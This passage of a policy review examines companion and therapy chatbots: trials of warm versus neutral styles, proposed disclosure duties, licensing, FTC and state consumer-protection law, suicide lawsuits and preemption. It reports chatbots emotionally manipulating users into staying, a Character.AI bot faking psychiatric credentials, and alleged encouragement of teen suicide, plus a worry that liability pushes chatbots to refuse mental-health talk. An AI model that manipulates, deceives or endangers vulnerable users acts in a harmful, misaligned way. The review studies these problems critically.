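### What a neutral chatbot would lose

De Freitas's own work provides the main argument against neutrality. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated this effect in advance. In another experiment, participants felt less lonely after using a companion for a week. The researchers also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. The companion's conversational skill explained part of the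 benefit, but feeling heard mattered more. A chatbot so neutral that it seemed cold would probably relieve loneliness less.

However, a chatbot can respond to someone's feelings without claiming to have feelings. "That sounds like a hard week" may be enough to make a person feel heard, while "I need you" also gives them a reason to feel guilty about leaving. De Freitas and Cohen's proposal seems much more attractive if neutrality rules out only the second kind of message. The loneliness experiments did not distinguish between the two kinds.

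Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the most direct test of humanlike style (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They mathematically adjusted the internal workings of one language model, Llama 3.1, and varied the strength of the adjustment to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have emotions and life experiences, and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

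The warm versions scored about 7 points higher out of 100 than the cold ones for being engaging, but no higher for being helpful. Their lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Users of the warm versions were also more attached. They were 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health.

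This result is compatible with the findings on loneliness, because De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt before and after a conversation, while Kirk and colleagues looked for changes over a month. De Freitas describes the benefit as at least temporary. A chat may bring relief for an evening without making someone less lonely in the long run. If so, users would lose some pleasure and comfort under a neutral default, but perhaps little of lasting value.

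Two other results from the trial complicate the proposal. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions because people found the most effusive ones less appealing, so making an effusive chatbot slightly less humanlike could make it more attractive. Participants who discussed personal and emotional matters also came to rely on the chatbot nearly 9 points more than those who discussed politics, while the difference between warm and cold versions was under 3 points. People may therefore come to depend on even a very plain chatbot if they tell it their troubles.

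Some evidence also suggests that a bond helps with treatment. Digital Watch's *UK study warns of risks behind emotional attachments to AI therapists* describes a University of Sussex study of feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot prescribed in England's National Health Service. The study found that the therapy worked best for users who felt emotionally close to the chatbot, but it also warned of the risks of such closeness. User feedback can't show whether the bond or the improvement came first, since people whose mood improves may grow fond of whatever they were using.

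The Flourish trial suggests that an app might also help users by prompting them to do things with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. Cachia and colleagues gave the app to about half of 486 students for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Students with the app reported somewhat better moods and a stronger sense of belonging. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among those with the app, while depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The effects were small, and some may have come from the attention of taking part, since the other students were only on a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company, and De Freitas owns shares in it. Because Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, is itself humanized, the trial can't show whether a plainer one would have done as well.

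Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of adults, few of whom had used a dedicated companion app, so the results may not carry over to people who already have a close bond with a chatbot. For them, an update that switched the chatbot to a neutral default would make their companion colder, and users in the Replika experiments expected to mourn that kind of change.

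## Proposed duties, consumer protection and liability

In their *Nature Medicine* paper, De Freitas and Cohen ask app makers to search for health-relevant edge cases before users encounter them, test how their apps handle them, publish the findings and explain what they have done in response. Ideally, a regulator would require all this. Carly also quotes more specific requests. An app should warn users in plain language that it feels no concern for them and can't provide therapy, and link to professional help. If it detects a crisis, it could switch to clinically validated therapy exercises.

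A scripted exercise has a real advantage over a generated reply because it can't call a suicidal user a coward. But the app switches to the exercise only if it recognizes the crisis, which the audited apps often failed to do. Someone with a suicide plan also probably needs a person more than an exercise. The warning is easy to add, but De Freitas and Cohen explain in later work on humanized chatbots why users may read it and carry on as before. The duty to search and disclose therefore matters most. A companion app company might disclose how often its chatbot offered help when testers hinted at suicide without using the word, and which messages the chatbot still misread after fixes.

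De Freitas later added a duty to plan for updates. He suggested to the Harvard Gazette that companies release an update first to less invested users, such as those on the free version, and watch their reactions before changing heavy users' companions. He also thinks companies should support communities where users can share their experiences. A trial on free users would reveal a buggy or unpleasant update, but it would probably underestimate grief because it would exclude the people most likely to grieve. Letting users restore the old version may help more, since that option reduced expected mourning in the Replika experiments. A company can't offer this when the old version is unsafe or a regulator has ordered the change, but it could still give users advance notice.

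### A new category or the device rules

De Freitas and Cohen suggest that regulators might classify these apps as "generative AI with health uses" instead of as medical devices. Such a category would depend on how people use an app, so a maker could not avoid it by leaving the word "depression" out of the app store description. The requirements would presumably also be lighter than those for devices, in that the maker would have to deal with dangerous failures but not run a trial to prove that the app improves health.

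EKFZ for Digital Health's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* summarizes two articles that researchers in Dresden published in 2025. In one, Max Ostermann and colleagues argue that a language model that provides therapy-like functions should have to meet medical device standards, with continuous monitoring, whatever its maker calls it. In the other, Mindy Nunez Duffourc and colleagues call for age verification and for risk assessments before AI characters go on sale. They also propose a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI that would monitor conversations for dangerous patterns and direct users to help. The classifier in Ash does a similar job, but Ash's maker runs it.

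The Dresden position is persuasive for a chatbot that effectively offers therapy, like the "Therapist" character on Character.AI. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* points out that device certification typically assumes a product with a fixed scope, and a program that answers any message doesn't have one. The Dresden researchers would therefore limit unapproved chatbots to basic, non-medical information, bar them from posing as therapists, and have them refer users elsewhere when they need professional support. That would give regulators a clearer boundary, but a user who wants to talk through a bad night would get much less help from the chatbot.

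*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the opposite view. It argues that wellness chatbots teach coping skills and mindfulness without claiming to treat anything, and that they do so cheaply and at any hour while mental health providers are scarce. Classifying them as medical devices would add an annual registration fee of $11,423, paperwork before sale and reports afterward. The article also argues that companies are already raising their standards voluntarily. For example, OpenAI has consulted mental health professionals about ChatGPT, and Anthropic has worked with the crisis service ThroughLine on Claude.

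The concern about cost is reasonable, although the fee is probably trivial compared with the price of a clinical trial. Cohen made a similar point about small firms in 2022. But Reason's best evidence weakens the case for its own classification. It cites a finding that the chatbot Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51%, and a maker that advertised such a result would be claiming to treat a disease. Its other evidence is a ten-week study by Ash's developers in which 72% of users reported less loneliness, which is a wellness benefit but a more modest one.

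The middle course partly answers each objection. A small company could afford to test its app against crisis messages even if it could not afford a trial, and it could not avoid the duty by keeping its marketing vague. But De Freitas and Cohen's proposal still needs a threshold for which apps it covers, because nearly every general-purpose chatbot has health uses. That threshold could be the share of conversations about mental health, or a design that invites users to confide. The proposal also needs a pass mark. If an app misses one crisis in ten and its maker admits this, a regulator would have to decide whether the admission is enough. Without a standard and someone to enforce it, companies would only have to publish a document that few distressed users would read.

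### Licensing and the practice of therapy

A regulator applying the duck test has to decide when a chatbot is providing therapy. State licensing laws raise the same question because they reserve medicine and psychotherapy for qualified people. Cohen's *AI Therapists vs Companions* lists licensure in its subtitle, along with wellness and liability. He returned to the subject with Roee Amir and Vardit Ravitsky in a 2026 Petrie-Flom Center essay, *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*.

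Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen give the example of a Character.AI chatbot named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When a Pennsylvania investigator described feeling sad, empty and unmotivated, Emilie raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. It also gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026. In May, the state's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, for practicing medicine without a license. Cohen and his coauthors believe this is the first such case a state medical board has taken to court over an AI chatbot.

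Pennsylvania law prohibits both practicing medicine without a license and pretending to be entitled to practice it. The board relied on the second prohibition, so it did not need to show that Emilie had hurt anyone or given a wrong answer. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect few cases to be this easy, because companies can stop their chatbots from claiming credentials and now have a strong reason to do so. Regulators would then have to show that a conversation was itself medical practice. With a human therapist, an appointment, a fee or a clinic helps to show this. A chatbot subscription covers both homework help and conversations about despair, and in mental health care the conversation is often both the examination and the treatment.

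A law specifically on AI therapy took effect in Illinois in August 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, it regulates administrative support, supplementary support and therapeutic communication. The law forbids selling AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. A therapist may use AI to write a standard welcome letter or explain a patient's insurance benefits, but remains responsible for the output. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) therefore overstates the law by calling it a complete ban on AI in behavioral health.

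The law applies to companies that advertise a chatbot therapist and to psychologists who let a chatbot treat patients, but not to physicians. *Governing AI for Mental Health* gives the example of a psychologist and a psychiatrist who use the same AI tool with the same patient, where only the psychologist faces greater liability. A larger gap is that a company may be able to avoid the law by dropping the word "therapy" and keeping the program. The same gap already weakens FDA review.

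Other states have followed Illinois anyway. Nevada adopted a similar measure in 2025, and five more states, including Colorado and Maine, restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that these laws rely largely on the states' power to license professionals, so they probably have much the same gap.

Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen would prefer rules written for conversational AI. They mention that the FDA has shown interest in a licensure-style review of generative AI devices. A regulator might test a chatbot's competence across many situations, much as a licensing exam tests a doctor's. But this idea concerns medical devices, and most wellness apps are not medical devices.

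### Deceptive and unfair practices

Consumer protection law applies whether or not a chatbot provides therapy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it at the federal level, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. De Freitas thinks that techniques that exploit users' attachment, perhaps without their noticing, could fall under the FTC's authority.

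A companion chatbot that begs a user to stay, saying it will suffer alone, is plausibly deceptive, since its maker has no basis for the claim. The company would reply that it had told users they were talking to an AI. The FTC would then have to show that the plea still misled reasonable people. The participants who answered Jessie's pleas politely may or may not have believed them. The curiosity message is harder to call deceptive, because it is true if the chatbot does have one more thing to say.

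An unfairness claim fits the curiosity message better. The company could claim little benefit, since the message did not make the chat more enjoyable, but it also took up very little of the average participant's time. The FTC can treat a small harm to a great many people as substantial, though it would have a stronger case with evidence that attached users lost sleep or kept paying for an app they wanted to quit. A company would also argue that anyone can close an app. De Freitas and Cohen's idea of contextual vulnerability could be used in reply, but a court would probably want proof of it from real users.

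Companies hold most of this proof in their conversation logs and their tests of different designs. The FTC can demand such records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they profit from engagement and how they assess the harms of companion chatbots. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though AI Standard of Care's *AI Companion Chatbot & Mental Health App Liability* refers to investigations of the seven companies.

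States have their own consumer protection laws and have gone further. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general gave 13 companies until January 16 to develop new safeguards against emotional manipulation and other risks, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies under its consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls this the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. The state accuses the company of encouraging suicide, isolation and "psychological manipulation", so the case may show how much evidence a court requires to treat a chatbot's conversation as an unlawful business practice.

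The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. De Freitas and Cohen think these rules might cover the tactics of companion apps, although the harm may again be too small to qualify. The list of vulnerable groups also leaves out people who are vulnerable only in certain contexts. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the Dresden researchers consider this requirement too weak to protect vulnerable users.

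### Negligence and product liability

People who have already been harmed can sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury. A company must guard only against risks it could foresee. After several published audits, makers of companion apps can no longer plausibly claim that they couldn't foresee suicidal users. Precautions also exist, and a plaintiff could ask why a companion app has nothing like Ash's classifier.

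Causation is harder to prove. People who die by suicide often had other troubles, and the family must show that the chatbot made a difference. The best-known suit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after an emotional and romantic involvement with a Character.AI chatbot. According to UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*, his mother alleged that the relationship worsened his depression and isolation, and that the chatbot failed to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The first allegation is probably stronger in law, because a company is responsible for dangers that its own product creates, while American courts seldom hold anyone liable merely for failing to rescue a stranger.

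Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability, arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. AI Standard of Care overstates the law in reporting that courts have ruled chatbots to be products subject to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Setzer case let product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That early ruling does not bind other courts. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury will decide whether the app caused the boy's death.

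In August 2025, another family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old boy to kill himself. A suit over the death of a 13-year-old girl followed in September, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel Lawsuits Allege AI Chatbots Encouraged Minors' Suicides, Mental Health Trauma*. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so a ruling against OpenAI would extend liability beyond apps that sell companionship. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), an overview of state liability law, also covers general chatbots that people use for health without the maker's prompting.

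Liability could also undermine De Freitas and Cohen's disclosure proposal. If a company tests its app, finds that it mishandles indirect references to suicide and releases it anyway, plaintiffs could use the company's report to show that it knew of the problem. A competitor that never tested its app could still claim not to have known. If disclosure is voluntary, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. This is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, as De Freitas and Cohen would ideally like.

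Some critics think liability would make chatbots worse. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that companies will do whatever limits their legal exposure, such as referring users to the 988 crisis line at any mention of distress or refusing to discuss mental health at all. An impersonal referral makes some people feel ashamed and more hopeless. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* adds that people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a clinician, partly because chatbot companies generally don't call the police.

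This objection is strong against any rule that judges an app by whether it displayed a hotline number. It is weaker against the suits already filed, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged suicide or deepened a child's isolation. A company can avoid doing either without ending the conversation whenever a user feels sad. The hard cases are those in which a chatbot listened kindly for weeks but did not insist on outside help. A court could find that negligent, although some users may have wanted a chatbot that listened without insisting on outside help.

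### State chatbot laws and federal preemption

New York and California regulate companion chatbots whether or not they offer therapy. New York's law took effect in November 2025. According to the Fuchsberg Law Firm, it requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to tell users, at the start of a session and periodically afterward, that they are talking to an AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025. According to La Vista (2026), it also requires the app to remind minors every three hours to take a break. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm.

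Cohen and De Freitas (2025), in *Mitigating Suicide Risk for Minors Involving AI Chatbots*, welcomed California's law but thought it should go further. The Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics funder, quotes them calling it "a foundation, not a finish line" and asking for safeguards based on evidence rather than "optics or box checking". For example, a reminder every three hours does not stop a chatbot from pleading with a child to stay one more minute.

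Federal preemption could override some of these state laws. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, discusses an executive order of December 11, 2025 that "purports to undo most state legislation" on AI. Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, removing a ten-year moratorium on them from one bill and preemption language from another. The paper also discusses the merits of letting states experiment with health care regulation while federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects patients. An executive order cannot normally cancel a state statute by itself, so how far states can experiment depends mainly on Congress and the courts.

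In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while letting states enforce their child protection, fraud and consumer protection laws, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* describes a rival bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that also prioritizes preemption but takes a different approach. Under the White House plan, Kentucky's consumer protection claims would probably survive, and so might California's rules for minors. Illinois's therapy law would be more vulnerable to preemption because it singles out AI, and a company could call its restrictions an undue burden, though the state could defend it as ordinary licensing of a health profession.
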